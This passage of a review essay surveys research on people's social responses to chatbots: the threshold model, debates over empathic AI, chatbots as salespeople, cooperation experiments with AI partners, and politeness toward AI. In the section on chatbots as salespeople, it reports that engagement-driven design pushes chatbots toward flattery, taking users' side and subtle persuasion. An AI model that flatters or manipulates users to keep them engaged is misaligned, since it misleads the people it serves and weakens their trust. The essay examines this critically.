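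The studies date from 2003 to 2024, and none used generative AI, the technology behind current chatbots. Zhou and colleagues found some experiments that did, but none met their inclusion criteria. Most of the machines followed fixed rules, used older kinds of machine learning or had a hidden human operator. Those with a hidden operator come closest to a current chatbot because a person can respond flexibly, although operators often follow a script. Participants rated these machines about as highly as human partners on rapport, empathy and similar qualities (0.12). Most studies covered a single session, so they can't show whether the discount shrinks or grows over months of use.

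### The Threshold Model of Social Influence

Blascovich and colleagues developed the Threshold Model of Social Influence to explain why people treat only some virtual characters as people. According to *It doesn't matter what you are!* (von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues, 2010), the model assumes that people respond socially once they feel they are having a meaningful exchange with somebody. This feeling depends on whether they believe a person controls the character and on how realistically the character behaves.

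Realistic behavior and the knowledge that a human is in control can make up for each other. If people know that a friend is controlling a crude cartoon figure, they respond to it socially even if it barely moves. If they know that a program controls it, they respond socially only if it behaves so realistically that they could not otherwise tell it from one under human control. Zhou and colleagues add that the model applies to deliberate social responses, and that automatic, low-level reactions should be the same in both cases.

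The threshold model and the computers-are-social-actors thesis make different predictions that researchers can test. The model predicts that realistic behaviour matters a great deal when people think they face a program and much less when they think they face a person. The thesis predicts that this belief makes no difference. Von der Pütten and colleagues had people talk about themselves to a virtual listener, telling some that a person controlled it and others that it was a program. In each group, the listener either gave human-like feedback or did not react. The belief made hardly any difference to how people rated the listener or behaved towards it, while the feedback affected both.

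Earlier experiments had been less clear. In one, people did worse at an unfamiliar task in front of a character if they thought a person controlled it, as they do in front of a human audience, but not if they thought it was a program. This fits the model, but people did not show the expected improvement on well-practised tasks, where an audience should help. In another, participants heard the same recorded interviewer but believed it was either a human or a computer. They smiled more and filled more silences for the "human", but their ratings of the interviewer and their own mood did not differ. If smiling is automatic, this is a problem for the model, because beliefs shouldn't affect automatic reactions. However, smiling may be partly a deliberate courtesy.

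The model, like Lombard and Xu's revision of the thesis, could explain Heyselaar's null result, but it gives little reason to expect a null result with current chatbots. Kara's overview for an AI ethics institute in Munich cites a 2025 experiment by Jones and Bergen in which language models passed the Turing test, meaning that people could not tell their conversation from a human's. Software that realistic should cross the threshold even for users who know it is software. Telling users that they are talking to an AI removes the belief in a human partner but doesn't make the chatbot less realistic, so the effect would depend on how far above the threshold the chatbot already is.

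Some researchers think people have good reason to discount sympathy from machines. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) starts from the finding that people value a sympathetic message less if they believe AI edited it. The paper proposes that human sympathy takes effort, so the recipient can infer from it how close the other person feels and whether they will help in future. Sympathy that takes no effort carries much less of that information. On this account, people do not assume that an attentive partner cares, at least once they know how little effort its attention took.

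### What a warm manner is good for

Defenders of warm chatbots mostly accept that people respond to chatbots socially. They dispute that attachment leads to harm, because they think a chatbot can comfort someone without caring about that person.

Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *In praise of empathic AI*, make this case most clearly. They are three psychologists and a philosopher who had previously disagreed about whether empathy is a good thing. They set aside whether AI can feel anything and ask how its words affect the person who receives them. In their view, people can feel cared for by a chatbot much as they can be absorbed in the life of a television character they know is fictional. People may also confide in software more readily because they are less afraid of being judged. Human listeners, by contrast, tire of giving sympathy, tend to avoid giving it to strangers, and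 give more of it to members of their own group.

Inzlicht and colleagues' evidence is suggestive. In one study, health professionals compared ChatGPT's answers to medical questions on the forum Reddit with answers from verified doctors, and rated ChatGPT higher for both quality and bedside manner. But the raters were not the patients, and Inzlicht and colleagues say researchers now need to ask the people who receive the sympathy. They base their claim that ChatGPT does not tire or favour one group over another on their own trials with a few prompts. They also cite an experiment in which people disclosed more to a virtual interviewer when they thought no human was involved. But Zhou and colleagues' pooled result for self-disclosure was close to zero, so this advantage probably depends on the situation and may be largest when the subject is embarrassing.

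Bloom, one of the four, later wrote in *The New Yorker* that the paper "did not go over especially well" in his corner of academia. He says it argued that the latest AI systems might, in certain ways, be better company than many real people, and that critics should consider what this could offer the lonely.

*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, found that many people had turned to AI when they were isolated or when their existing support felt insufficient. They often described its replies as empathetic, though they knew it was artificial. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) is mostly about dangers, but it accepts that companion chatbots can offer support that people would otherwise go without, for example where mental health care is scarce or carries a stigma. For such people, the alternative to a warm chatbot is often no support at all. A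 cold chatbot would spare them the risk of attachment but would not give them the support they came for.

A careless attempt to make chatbots less human-like could do harm. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo say they think that reminding people a chatbot is not human could distress those who use it because they are lonely. This is an opinion, not an experimental result, but the risk is missing from the argument that people's reflexive responses to chatbots lead to harm.

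Some researchers also defend human-like design on more practical grounds. Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing Machines*, argue that familiar ways of talking make a system easier to use, and that researchers have focused so much on the risks that they give designers little guidance. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) adds that such design can help people who find technology difficult, including children, older adults and people with disabilities. Kara cites a study in which older patients were more likely to keep up their exercises when a sociable robot guided them.

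Xiao and colleagues argue that designers should adjust how human-like a system is to suit its abilities, its purpose and the user's culture, rather than always making it as human-like as possible. The word "maybe", for example, sounds polite to Americans and evasive to Koreans. They would use a conversational style for teaching, play it down for financial transactions, and make legal chatbots less human-like because human-like behaviour could suggest false authority. If a system is too human-like, users expect too much and are angrier when it fails. Users also quickly judge stock phrases of sympathy to be insincere.

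This amounts to claiming that designers can make premise 3 false by matching human-like cues to the agent's competence. The idea is attractive but hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, whose competence varies so much between tasks that any single setting would be wrong for some of them. Adjusting the tone for each task would require the chatbot to detect the tasks it does badly. Xiao and colleagues ran no user studies, and acknowledge that designers may not control all of a commercial model's human-like behaviour.

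Inzlicht and colleagues concede several risks. People who get used to a chatbot's tireless sympathy may find their friends' sympathy disappointing, and then become lonelier. They may also lose practice in comforting others. A chatbot that sympathises with everything might encourage someone to exploit a partner or a relative. The researchers also say that a chatbot must never hide that it is an AI.

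*Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* argues that people will stop asking each other for sympathy, and stop giving it, because chatbots offer it without the drawbacks of human support. Asking a friend is often an imposition, therapy can be expensive, and people who confide in others often get unwelcome advice. The case for warm chatbots also starts from the observation that artificial sympathy is easier to get than the human kind, but it reaches the opposite conclusion. Which conclusion is right depends on whether a chatbot's support adds to what people get from each other or replaces it, and that could well differ between users. Someone with no friends nearby has little to replace, but companies offer the same chatbot to people with plenty of friends. The evidence on loneliness is also mixed, and Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study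 Finds* reports that some users felt lonelier after opening up to chatbots.

### Chatbots as salespeople

Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, agree with Weizenbaum's successors about where trust in chatbots comes from. Factory operators learn how far to trust a machine through training, certification and long experience with it. Chatbot users have little of this, and Gulati and Oliver think they rely instead on whether the chatbot writes fluently, seems socially present, responds promptly and consistently, and saves them effort. They expect the resulting trust to be higher, quicker to form and less calibrated than trust in industrial machines. This does not contradict Zhou and colleagues, who compared machines with people, not with other machines.

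Gulati and Oliver propose that we stop thinking of chatbots as companions or assistants and see them as "highly skilled salespeople". Good salespeople listen, show empathy and adapt to the customer, who feels understood and becomes less guarded. A chatbot's fluent, polite and attentive replies can have the same effect. A salesperson also works for somebody else, and similarly the organisation that deploys a chatbot sets its goals, which may be to keep people using it, collect their data or steer them towards a purchase. Gulati and Oliver see the announcement that ChatGPT may carry advertising as a sign that this conflict of interest is growing. They add that a human salesperson, unlike a chatbot, is at least morally accountable.

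They therefore accept most of the argument from reflex to harm. They agree that people's social responses make them easier to influence, but think that whether this hurts them depends largely on what the deployer wants. A friendly manner could persuade the same person to see a doctor or to buy a useless supplement. Their remedies therefore differ from those that follow from the reflex alone. Gulati and Oliver want designers to make a system's limits clear, but they also want companies to disclose their commercial aims and submit to audits, and regulators to treat chatbots as persuasive agents.

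The comparison with a salesperson is useful because people already know how to deal with one. A customer can enjoy chatting with a car salesman and still have a mechanic look at the car, because he knows the dealership pays the salesman a commission. He doesn't have to suppress his social response or remind himself that the salesman isn't a friend. If chatbot users thought the same way, they could enjoy the warmth and still check the answers.

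But the comparison does not cover the tenant's problem. Nobody earns anything by telling her that the notice period is one month when it is two. She over-trusts the chatbot because it sounds competent even when it is wrong, and a chatbot run by a charity could mislead her in the same way. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* is a short workshop position paper and offers no measurements for its claim that deployers' aims are "rarely aligned" with users' wellbeing. Some of its other suggestions are also guesses, such as Gulati and Oliver's idea that companies may avoid giving chatbots faces because a visible face would make people feel watched and less willing to confide. That is plausible, and it would mean that a weaker human-like cue can sometimes win more trust than a stronger one, which Lombard and Xu's ranking of cues does not predict.

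Engagement incentives can make a chatbot manipulative even if it has no sales pitch and the company doesn't mean to manipulate anyone. A company earns more when people use its chatbot more, so it tries out different versions and keeps those that people use most. If people return more often to a chatbot that flatters them, takes their side and ends each reply with a question, the company will tend to end up with such a chatbot, whether or not it is good for them. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) names engagement-focused design as one force behind chatbots' sycophantic and subtly persuasive behaviour. An honest company could also lose customers to a less honest one since, as Gulati and Oliver suggest, users may trust a chatbot less once they learn its error rates and how it uses their data.

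The strength of this pressure depends on how a company makes money. A company funded by advertising earns more when people spend longer in conversation. One that charges a flat monthly fee earns nothing from the extra hours and has to supply the computing power for them, but it does benefit from whatever makes people renew. A business that buys a chatbot for its staff may care more about correct answers than about whether the staff enjoy talking to it. Incentives also don't explain the human-like cues that are by-products of training.

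*The Rise of AI Companions* also cites research in which chatbots designed for psychological support had good results. This fits the idea that the maker's aims decide whether people benefit. But therapy chatbots differ from companion chatbots in many other ways, including who uses them and for how long. A fairer test would give two similar groups equally warm chatbots, one tuned to maximise use and the other to help its users, and see whether only the first did harm. If they did equal harm, the makers' motives would matter much less than Gulati and Oliver suppose.

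### Where the four views differ

The table compares these three views with the view that social responses are automatic and therefore risky. Proponents do not all discuss every question, so some entries show what a view implies. For example, the question about accuracy has mostly come up in experiments on sycophancy.

| Disputed point | Automatic and risky | Users discount machines | Warmth helps | Makers are the hazard |
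|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do social responses to machines match those between people? | Yes, if the cues are strong enough | Only partly: people show machines less generosity and guilt | Closely enough for people to feel heard | Closely enough for companies to exploit |
| Do they raise trust? | Yes, beyond what reliability warrants | Not much: trust follows performance | Yes, which is useful if the cues match the system's abilities | Yes, and the deployer benefits |
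| Does warmth cost accuracy? | It makes errors harder to notice, even if there are no more of them | It matters little, because users judge results | Not if designers combine it with honesty | Yes, where flattery keeps people coming back |
| Does use harm wellbeing? | Yes, for people who become dependent | Rarely, because few people mistake a chatbot for a friend | It helps people who lack support, with some risk to their other relationships | It depends on what the maker designs the chatbot to achieve |

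## Do people cooperate with AI as they do with people?

In the studies that Zhou and colleagues pooled, people were less generous to machines than to other people, but none of those machines used generative AI. In more recent experiments, people played games for money with language models, sometimes after talking to them.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) used the payoffs below. The first number in each cell is the payoff for "you" and the second is the payoff for the partner.

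| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 30, 30 | 0, 37 |
| You defect | 37, 0 | 17, 17 |

In a single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the partner does. A defector gets 37 instead of 30 if the partner cooperates, and 17 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both players reason this way, they get 17 each, when they could have had 30 each by cooperating.

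Repetition changes this. Each round in the experiment had an 80% chance of leading to another, so a game lasted 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 rounds on average. Suppose the partner starts by cooperating but answers any defection by defecting for the rest of the game, a strategy called grim trigger. The expected earnings are then:

- steady cooperation: 30 × 5 = 150
- defecting throughout: 37 in the first round, then 17 in each of the four further rounds expected on average, or 37 + (17 × 4) = 105

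Waiting a few rounds before defecting doesn't help, because the expected number of remaining rounds is always the same. A player who defects gains 7 points now but loses 13 in every later round, so defecting raises the player's expected total only if the chance of another round is below 35%.

The best choice depends on the partner. Against someone who always cooperates, defecting throughout earns 37 × 5 = 185 points. Against someone who always defects, a player who cooperates first and then switches to defecting earns 17 × 4 = 68, while one who defects from the start earns 85. If the partner must be either a grim-trigger player or a constant defector, opening with cooperation risks 17 points to gain 45, which is worthwhile if the chance of a grim-trigger player is at least 17 ÷ (17 + 45), or about 27%. Talking beforehand can raise a player's estimate of that chance, although neither player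 has to do what they say.

### Talking to GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos recruited 234 people through two British university laboratories. Each played seven games and earned about £15 on average. Three groups knew they were playing against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. One played without chatting, another chatted with the AI once before each game, and the third chatted with it before every round. A fourth group chatted before every round with another participant. The AI had no memory of earlier games.

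The table shows how often people cooperated, followed by estimates of how many used each of four strategies. Tit-for-tat means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. The remaining players fitted two less familiar strategies.

| Partner and talk | Cooperation | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, silent | 49% | 6% | 9% | 40% | 40% |
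| AI, one chat | 84% | 14% | 8% | 56% | 2% |
| AI, chat every round | 85% | 40% | 0% | 12% | 6% |
| Human, chat every round | 76% | 15% | 40% | 28% | 5% |

A single chat raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further chats added less than one point. Anwar and Georgalos followed the design of a 2024 experiment between humans by Dvorak and Fehrler, in which chatting before every round added about 11 points to the effect of a single chat. People can use later chats to repair a broken agreement. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round in about 90% of games or more, so there was less to repair.

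With chat before every round, people cooperated 8.4 points more with the AI than with a human. The difference was borderline significant (p = 0.051) and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. This is too weak to show that people prefer the AI, but there is no sign that they cooperate less with a machine.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The human pairs had 40 seconds for each chat, while people talking to the AI had two minutes. The human pairs also played in Birmingham, while the people who chatted with the AI played in Lancaster. The silent group played in Birmingham too, although a change of laboratory is unlikely to explain a jump of 35 points. More importantly, there were no silent human pairs, so the experiment can't show whether talking removed a machine penalty or whether these players would not have had one anyway.

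Anwar and Georgalos also report that players almost always kept conditional promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats to punish. These figures combine people's statements with the AI's, and the AI made nearly all of the promises and threats, so they are poor evidence on whether people feel bound by a promise to a machine.

### Is unconditional cooperation over-trust?

On these estimates, many people who would retaliate against a human don't retaliate against an AI. That could be over-trust, since someone who always cooperates with a partner who always defects earns nothing.

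However, these estimates are uncertain. Unconditional cooperators, tit-for-tat players and grim-trigger players all behave the same way until someone defects, so only the rounds after a defection can distinguish them. Those were 16% of the rounds among people who chatted with the AI every time. The fall in tit-for-tat is statistically significant, but the rise in unconditional cooperation is not quite (p = 0.062). People who chatted only once with the same AI mostly fitted grim trigger, the least forgiving strategy in the table. If people simply presumed that an AI was benign, they should have cooperated unconditionally there too.

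Even if the estimates are right, they can't show over-trust, because the AI, GPT-5.2, was reliable. When cooperation broke down, the human had defected first in 82% to nearly 100% of cases, depending on the group. GPT-5.2 mostly behaved like a tit-for-tat player, and the best reply to tit-for-tat under these payoffs is to cooperate every time, so a person who judges the AI correctly will make the same choices and earn the same 150 points as one who trusts it blindly.

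To find out whether people over-trust an AI partner, experimenters need a partner that sometimes breaks its promises, so they can measure how soon people stop cooperating. Studies of over-reliance on an adviser likewise have to include some wrong answers in order to count how many a user accepts.

### Evidence for a machine penalty

Other experiments find that people treat AI partners worse than human ones. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine online experiments in which people played games only once and without communicating. In the prisoner's dilemma, 49% of people cooperated with a human and 36% with an AI, even though the AI was as likely to cooperate as human players had been in the same position.

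Their trust game makes the reason clearer. The first player could end the game with 30 points for each player or pass the decision to the second, who could either give both players 70 or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. About three-quarters of first players took the risk, whether the second player was a human (74%) or an AI (78%). But when people played second and the first player had trusted them, 75% shared with a human and only 34% with an AI. People expected the AI to cooperate about as often as a human, but they were more willing to take advantage of it when it did.

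Karpus and colleagues used the stag hunt game to test whether people just want to beat machines. In this game, a player who defects against a cooperative partner scores more than the partner but 50 points less than if both had cooperated. The cooperation rate was 80% with the AI and 86% with a human, not a significant difference. People seem to exploit an AI when they profit from it, but mostly don't give up points just to beat it.

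Guilt may explain much of the gap. Karpus and colleagues designed another game in which the partner's cooperation was a pure act of kindness. In that game, 43% of people returned a human's kindness and 22% returned an AI's. Those who took advantage of the AI reported much less guilt than those who took advantage of a human.

People cooperated less when an AI made decisions for another person, even though that person gained or lost by the outcome, in an online experiment with 3,552 people (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025, *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*). Their behaviour therefore can't be justified by an AI having no use for money. In the prisoner's dilemma, 49% cooperated when ChatGPT decided for the other person, compared with 56% when the other person decided. People also behaved less generously or less cooperatively in four other games.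 Asking ChatGPT to take account of the other person's preferences made no difference.

The 7-point penalty is about half the one Karpus and colleagues found. Concern for the person behind the AI might restrain people somewhat, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure. Their results on trust also differ. In the trust game run by Dvorak and colleagues, 74% of first players trusted a human and only 62% trusted ChatGPT. These participants made one decision for each kind of partner, side by side, which may have encouraged them to treat the two differently, whereas participants in the earlier experiments met only one kind.

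### Fair agents and merely nice ones

In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) found that whether there was a penalty depended on the AI's behaviour. They recruited 1,152 students in China to play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner in each round. Players exchanged messages twice before choosing. The AI partners ran on GPT-4 with one of three personas: a cooperative one that tried to help the human, a selfish one, and a fair one that balanced its own interest against the common interest, slightly favouring its own.

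Students who knew what they were playing with cooperated with the fair agents about as much as humans did with each other. They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with the cooperative agents and about one standard deviation less with the selfish ones.

The selfish agents partly test whether people keep trusting a fluent agent that lets them down, which GPT-5.2 could not test because it behaved well. The selfish agents talked fluently, often agreed to cooperate, and then frequently defected, and people did not keep trusting them. But the players saw the result of every round immediately, whereas someone who takes a chatbot's legal advice may not learn for weeks that it was wrong.

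Students cooperated less with the cooperative agents than with humans, even though they rated these agents as more trustworthy and likeable than human partners. They also rated the cooperative agents' messages as clearer and more courteous than those of the fair agents. This counts against the idea that human-like warmth earns good treatment, since people can evidently be ready to exploit an agent they rate as trustworthy.

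Wang and colleagues suggest that fair agents did better because they resembled people, who usually cooperate but stop if others don't. They found that people cooperated most with agents that broke promises occasionally, and less with agents that never did or often did. They describe this pattern as a correlation, and it combines three personas that differed in many other ways, so it doesn't show that an AI should lie now and then. In the British experiment, people often cooperated with GPT-5.2, which mostly followed the rule it had stated.

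The students also broke promises to every kind of agent, including the fair ones, more often than promises to humans. The fair agents made up for this by reaching more agreements. So people can cooperate as much with agents as with humans overall and still feel less bound by a particular social rule, in this case keeping their word.

### Rewards, punishments and the belief that a partner is a machine

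Real machines also behave differently from people, and in a long game one odd move can ruin cooperation. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by deceiving some of their nearly 2,000 participants. Everyone played in a group of four humans, but in some groups the experimenters told each person that the other three were machines.

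The groups played 20 rounds of a public goods game, a prisoner's dilemma for several players. Each player decides how many tokens to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiply by 1.6 and divide equally. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 to every player, so the giver loses 0.6 while the group as a whole gains 0.6.

People who thought they were playing with machines contributed less. The table gives the plausible range of the gap (the 95% confidence interval) under different rules.

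| What players could do after each round | Gap in contributions, in tokens |
|---|---|
| See only the total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each player's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| Also pay to reward others | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| Also pay to punish others | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Reward or punish | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards alone or punishments alone raised contributions for both kinds of partner, so the gap remained. When both were available, Makovi and colleagues found no credible gap. They had not predicted this and explained it only after looking at the data. People who received two or three rewards from supposed machines tended to contribute less in the next round, as if testing how little they could give. The threat of punishment seems to have stopped this, although people rarely punished anyone.

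The last range still allows for a gap of two tokens, so "no credible gap" does not mean "no gap". The other gaps may exaggerate how much less a person would give to real machines that contributed steadily. In the deceived groups, all four players thought their partners were machines, so each was reacting to people who were also holding back, and a small initial reluctance could have grown over 20 rounds. The larger gap would still come from a false belief about the partners.

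### The United States and Japan

The penalty also varies by country. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated two of the 2021 games with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with the American ones.

| Share who cooperated | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |
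| Trust game, second player, United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust game, second player, Japan | 66% | 56% |

Japanese players who exploited an AI reported an average guilt of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans. Americans felt more guilt about exploiting a human but still averaged only 1.5, so it is easy to overstate the contrast between feeling guilt towards people and feeling none towards machines.

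Karpus and colleagues mention other research in which Japanese people were more likely than Americans to believe that robots can feel emotions. If believing that a machine has feelings makes people treat it better, anthropomorphism has a good effect, at least for the machine. But the link between guilt and cooperation here is only a correlation. Japanese players might also worry more about their reputation, or think more about a person who would benefit from the AI's success.

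The difference between Japan and the United States was clear in the trust game but uncertain in the prisoner's dilemma. The experiment also does not show that Japanese people treat AI and humans equally. In the trust game, Japanese participants shared 10 percentage points less often with an AI than with a human, and Karpus and colleagues calculate that they had only a 23% chance of detecting a gap that small. The gap is probably smaller in Japan than in the United States, but it is unclear whether Japan has one at all.

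### Mixed groups, labels and disclosure

Most of these games set one person against one AI, or one person against a group of only supposed machines. The penalty may disappear in groups that include other people. When Makovi and colleagues told players that only one or two of the other three group members were machines, contributions were no lower than in groups that players believed were all human.

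In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had 236 people play ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of three humans and one simple program, which they labelled as either a human or an AI. Each player had 100 tokens per round. Average contributions differed by less than half a token between the two labels, and the data ruled out a difference of more than 5 tokens in either direction. People gave more when the rest of their group had given more in the previous round, and this effect was about equally strong under both labels.

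The program followed one of three strategies (giving everything, giving nothing, or matching the group's average), and these also made no significant difference. Players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the fourth member had done. The experiment shows that people respond to the group's behaviour. It doesn't show that they respond to what an AI does and ignore what it is, or how they would respond to an AI whose selfishness they could see. Holding back also hurt two or three fellow humans, which gave players a reason to keep contributing whatever they thought of the AI.

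Hiding the AI can remove the penalty too. In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, people who did not know whether a human or ChatGPT was deciding behaved as they did towards a human, even though they expected others to use ChatGPT often. Participants did use it often, for 41% of decisions when their partner couldn't tell and 38% when the partner could. Karpus and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, in which cooperation with a program collapsed over repeated play once people knew it was a program. A company that discloses its AI therefore risks losing cooperation, and customers can be better off not asking whether they are dealing with one.

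Designers have also tried to make machines seem more human without concealing what they are. According to Wang and colleagues, human-like faces and displays of emotion have had little effect on cooperation, but some studies increased it with gender cues, such as giving a machine long hair to make it look female. This fits the Stanford finding that people applied gender stereotypes to computer voices. Makovi and colleagues object that such designs exploit gender biases and may strengthen them. It is odd that long hair should increase cooperation when displays of emotion do not, and the weak effect of human-like features in general is hard to reconcile with the view that stronger cues bring stronger social responses.

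### Why the results differ

The table sets the experiments side by side.

| Experiment | Rounds with the same partner | Talk | AI partner | Cooperation compared with human partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpus and colleagues, United States | 1 | No | Cooperated as often as people | Lower |
| Karpus and colleagues, Japan | 1 | No | Cooperated as often as people | About the same; a small gap is possible |
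| Dvorak and colleagues | 1 | No | ChatGPT, deciding for a person | Lower |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 | Yes | GPT-4 as cooperative, selfish or fair | Lower, except with fair agents |
| Makovi and colleagues | 20 | No | Humans described as machines | Lower, unless players could both reward and punish |
| Mutzner and colleagues | 10 | No | One program among three humans | The same |
| Anwar and Georgalos | 5 on average | Yes | GPT-5.2, which usually cooperated first and retaliated | At least as high |

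Repeated play alone does not make people cooperate with AI as much as they do with people. The gap lasted through 20 rounds in the groups Makovi and colleagues studied, and people in Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment stopped cooperating over repeated play with a partner they knew was a program. Talk helps a great deal, raising cooperation with GPT-5.2 from 49% to 84%, but talk alone isn't enough. The cooperative agents Wang and colleagues built talked better than the fair ones but still received less cooperation than a human. Karpus and colleagues also mention a 2021 experiment in which people cooperated less with a talking robot than with each other, although human-robot pairs did better than human pairs.

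The partner's behaviour matters more than either of the other two suggests. GPT-5.2 was friendly at first but answered defection with defection. Without chat, it retaliated for 2.4 rounds on average, while people were much more forgiving. Other models may play differently. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) found in *Playing repeated games with large language models* that GPT-4's play changed when they gave it more information about its opponent, and Wang and colleagues created three very different partners from one model by changing its instructions.

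In most of the results in the table, people cooperate with an AI about as readily as with a human when cooperating serves their own interest, and less readily when their only reason to cooperate is concern for the partner. In a repeated game against an AI that retaliates, cooperation is profitable, and a chat helps both sides settle on it. Cooperating also benefits players in the stag hunt and the first player in the trust game, who gains by trusting a partner likely to share. The second player in the trust game loses only a clear conscience by taking the money, and Americans treated the AI worst when they played this role.

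The fair agents are the main exception. Each student met each agent only once, so defecting always left the student better off, but students cooperated with these agents as much as with humans. Their cooperation correlated most strongly with how much they expected other students in the same position to cooperate. They may have been following what they saw as the local norm, a kind of social response that the guilt experiments don't measure.

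If this account is right, people who have an AI negotiate for them should choose one that states its terms, keeps to them and stops cooperating when the other side stops, rather than one that always gives way.

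## Are people polite to AI, and does politeness show trust?

In the cooperation games, treating an AI well could cost a player money, while saying please to a chatbot takes only one extra word. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reports a December 2024 survey by Future, which owns the site, in which 67% of AI users in the United States and 71% in Britain said they were always polite to AI.

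In a study of what people type to a chatbot, however, a language model classed 81.5% of conversations as blunt and 5.6% as polite. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations that Anthropic had sampled at random from the website of its chatbot Claude over two weeks in April and May 2026. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had the model label the conversations and saw only grouped results.

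### Counting people and counting conversations

The labels explain part of the gap. The table paraphrases the definitions that the researchers gave the model.

| Label | Definition | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rude | Dismissive, condescending or hostile language | 0.9% |
| Blunt | Terse commands or bare requests, with no softening and no acknowledgement of the AI's output | 81.5% |
| Neutral | A matter-of-fact tone without the usual polite markers | 11.6% |
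| Polite | "Please", "thank you", hedging or appreciation | 5.6% |
| Deferential | So much apology or hedging that users play down their own authority | 0.4% |

Somebody who types "notice period monthly tenancy" and leaves with the answer would fit the definition of "blunt", so the label doesn't necessarily mean bad manners. Blunt and neutral conversations are also hard to tell apart, since both lack polite markers. The safer conclusions are that about 6% of conversations were polite or more than polite, and that open rudeness was rare.

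The labels may contain many errors. The team checked each set of labels against human judgement on ten public ChatGPT conversations. The model agreed with the humans 56% of the time at first, and the team rewrote its instructions until it agreed every time on the same ten. Ten conversations are too few to estimate an error rate, and the privacy rules prevented the team from checking the labels on the Claude conversations.

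A survey also counts each person once, while conversation records count heavy users many times. Suppose that 70 of every 100 users are always polite and the other 30 never are. Polite conversations would make up only 6% of the total if each of the 30 had about 37 times as many conversations as each of the 70, which is hard to believe. If everyone is equally active, the 70 could produce the same 6% by being polite in about one in twelve of their conversations. They may remember the times they thanked a chatbot and forget the times they didn't.

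The survey was also done 16 months earlier than the other source and covered only Americans and Britons. Only about 260 of the American respondents and 230 of the British ones used AI, so each figure could be off by nearly six points either way, and the difference between the countries may be due to chance.

### Why people soften requests

The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson developed the best-known theory of politeness from the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the social value that people claim for themselves and expect others to honour. People want to be liked, and thanks and compliments help satisfy that wish. They also want to act freely, which a request threatens, so speakers soften it. *How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) gives the example of "Turn the music down", which a speaker can soften to "Could you turn the music down?" or replace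 with "The music is too loud".

In Brown and Levinson's theory, how much a speaker needs to soften a request depends on the sum of the social distance between speaker and hearer, the hearer's power over the speaker, and the size of the imposition. A chatbot has little power over its user, and asking it to reword a letter is no imposition, so the theory predicts blunt requests even from someone who regards the chatbot as a social partner. A surgeon who says "scalpel" to a nurse, for example, still regards the nurse as a person. The Claude figures are therefore weaker evidence against the computers-are-social-actors thesis than they first appear, although they suggest that people don't automatically word requests to a chatbot as they would to a stranger.

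Šekrst and Karlić go further and argue that a chatbot has no face to threaten, so softening a request serves no purpose. They compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from ChatGPT conversations that users had chosen to share publicly. Polite or friendly markers appeared in 16.2% of requests in 2023 and 10.9% in 2025. Requests also became shorter. For example, a user might have typed "translate this to English" in 2023 but only "to English" in 2025. Among requests for a task, the share that left the action unstated rose from 37% to 52%.

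Šekrst and Karlić think people now expect the chatbot to work out what they want. If they are right, courtesy declined while confidence in the system's competence grew, the opposite of what we would expect if politeness were a sign of trust. But ChatGPT gained many users in those two years, so the prompts from 2025 may come from different people rather than the same people with new habits. People also leave more unsaid in longer conversations, since "do the same for the rest" makes sense only after an earlier request.

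The 10.9% can't be compared directly with the 5.6% for Claude, because the first is a share of prompts and the second is a share of conversations. A conversation contains several prompts, each of which could include a "thanks", so the share of polite conversations should be higher. It is lower, perhaps because the model classified the tone of a whole conversation, while Šekrst and Karlić counted any politeness marker, including a greeting.

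### Politeness over the course of a conversation

*Mind your manners* (Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn, 2025) studied how politeness changes within single interactions, in a controlled experiment with 1,684 participants. According to *Talking Past the Machine* (Mitiaeva and Xiao, 2026), the experiment found that people became less polite to AI as the interaction went on, and that their politeness faded faster than it did between humans. One possible reason is that people feel obliged to match each other's politeness. Someone who turns curt with a colleague soon gets curt replies, whereas a chatbot usually stays courteous whatever the user types. The decline within one session also fits Heyselaar's novelty explanation better than the idea that politeness to AI is a reflex people can't outgrow.

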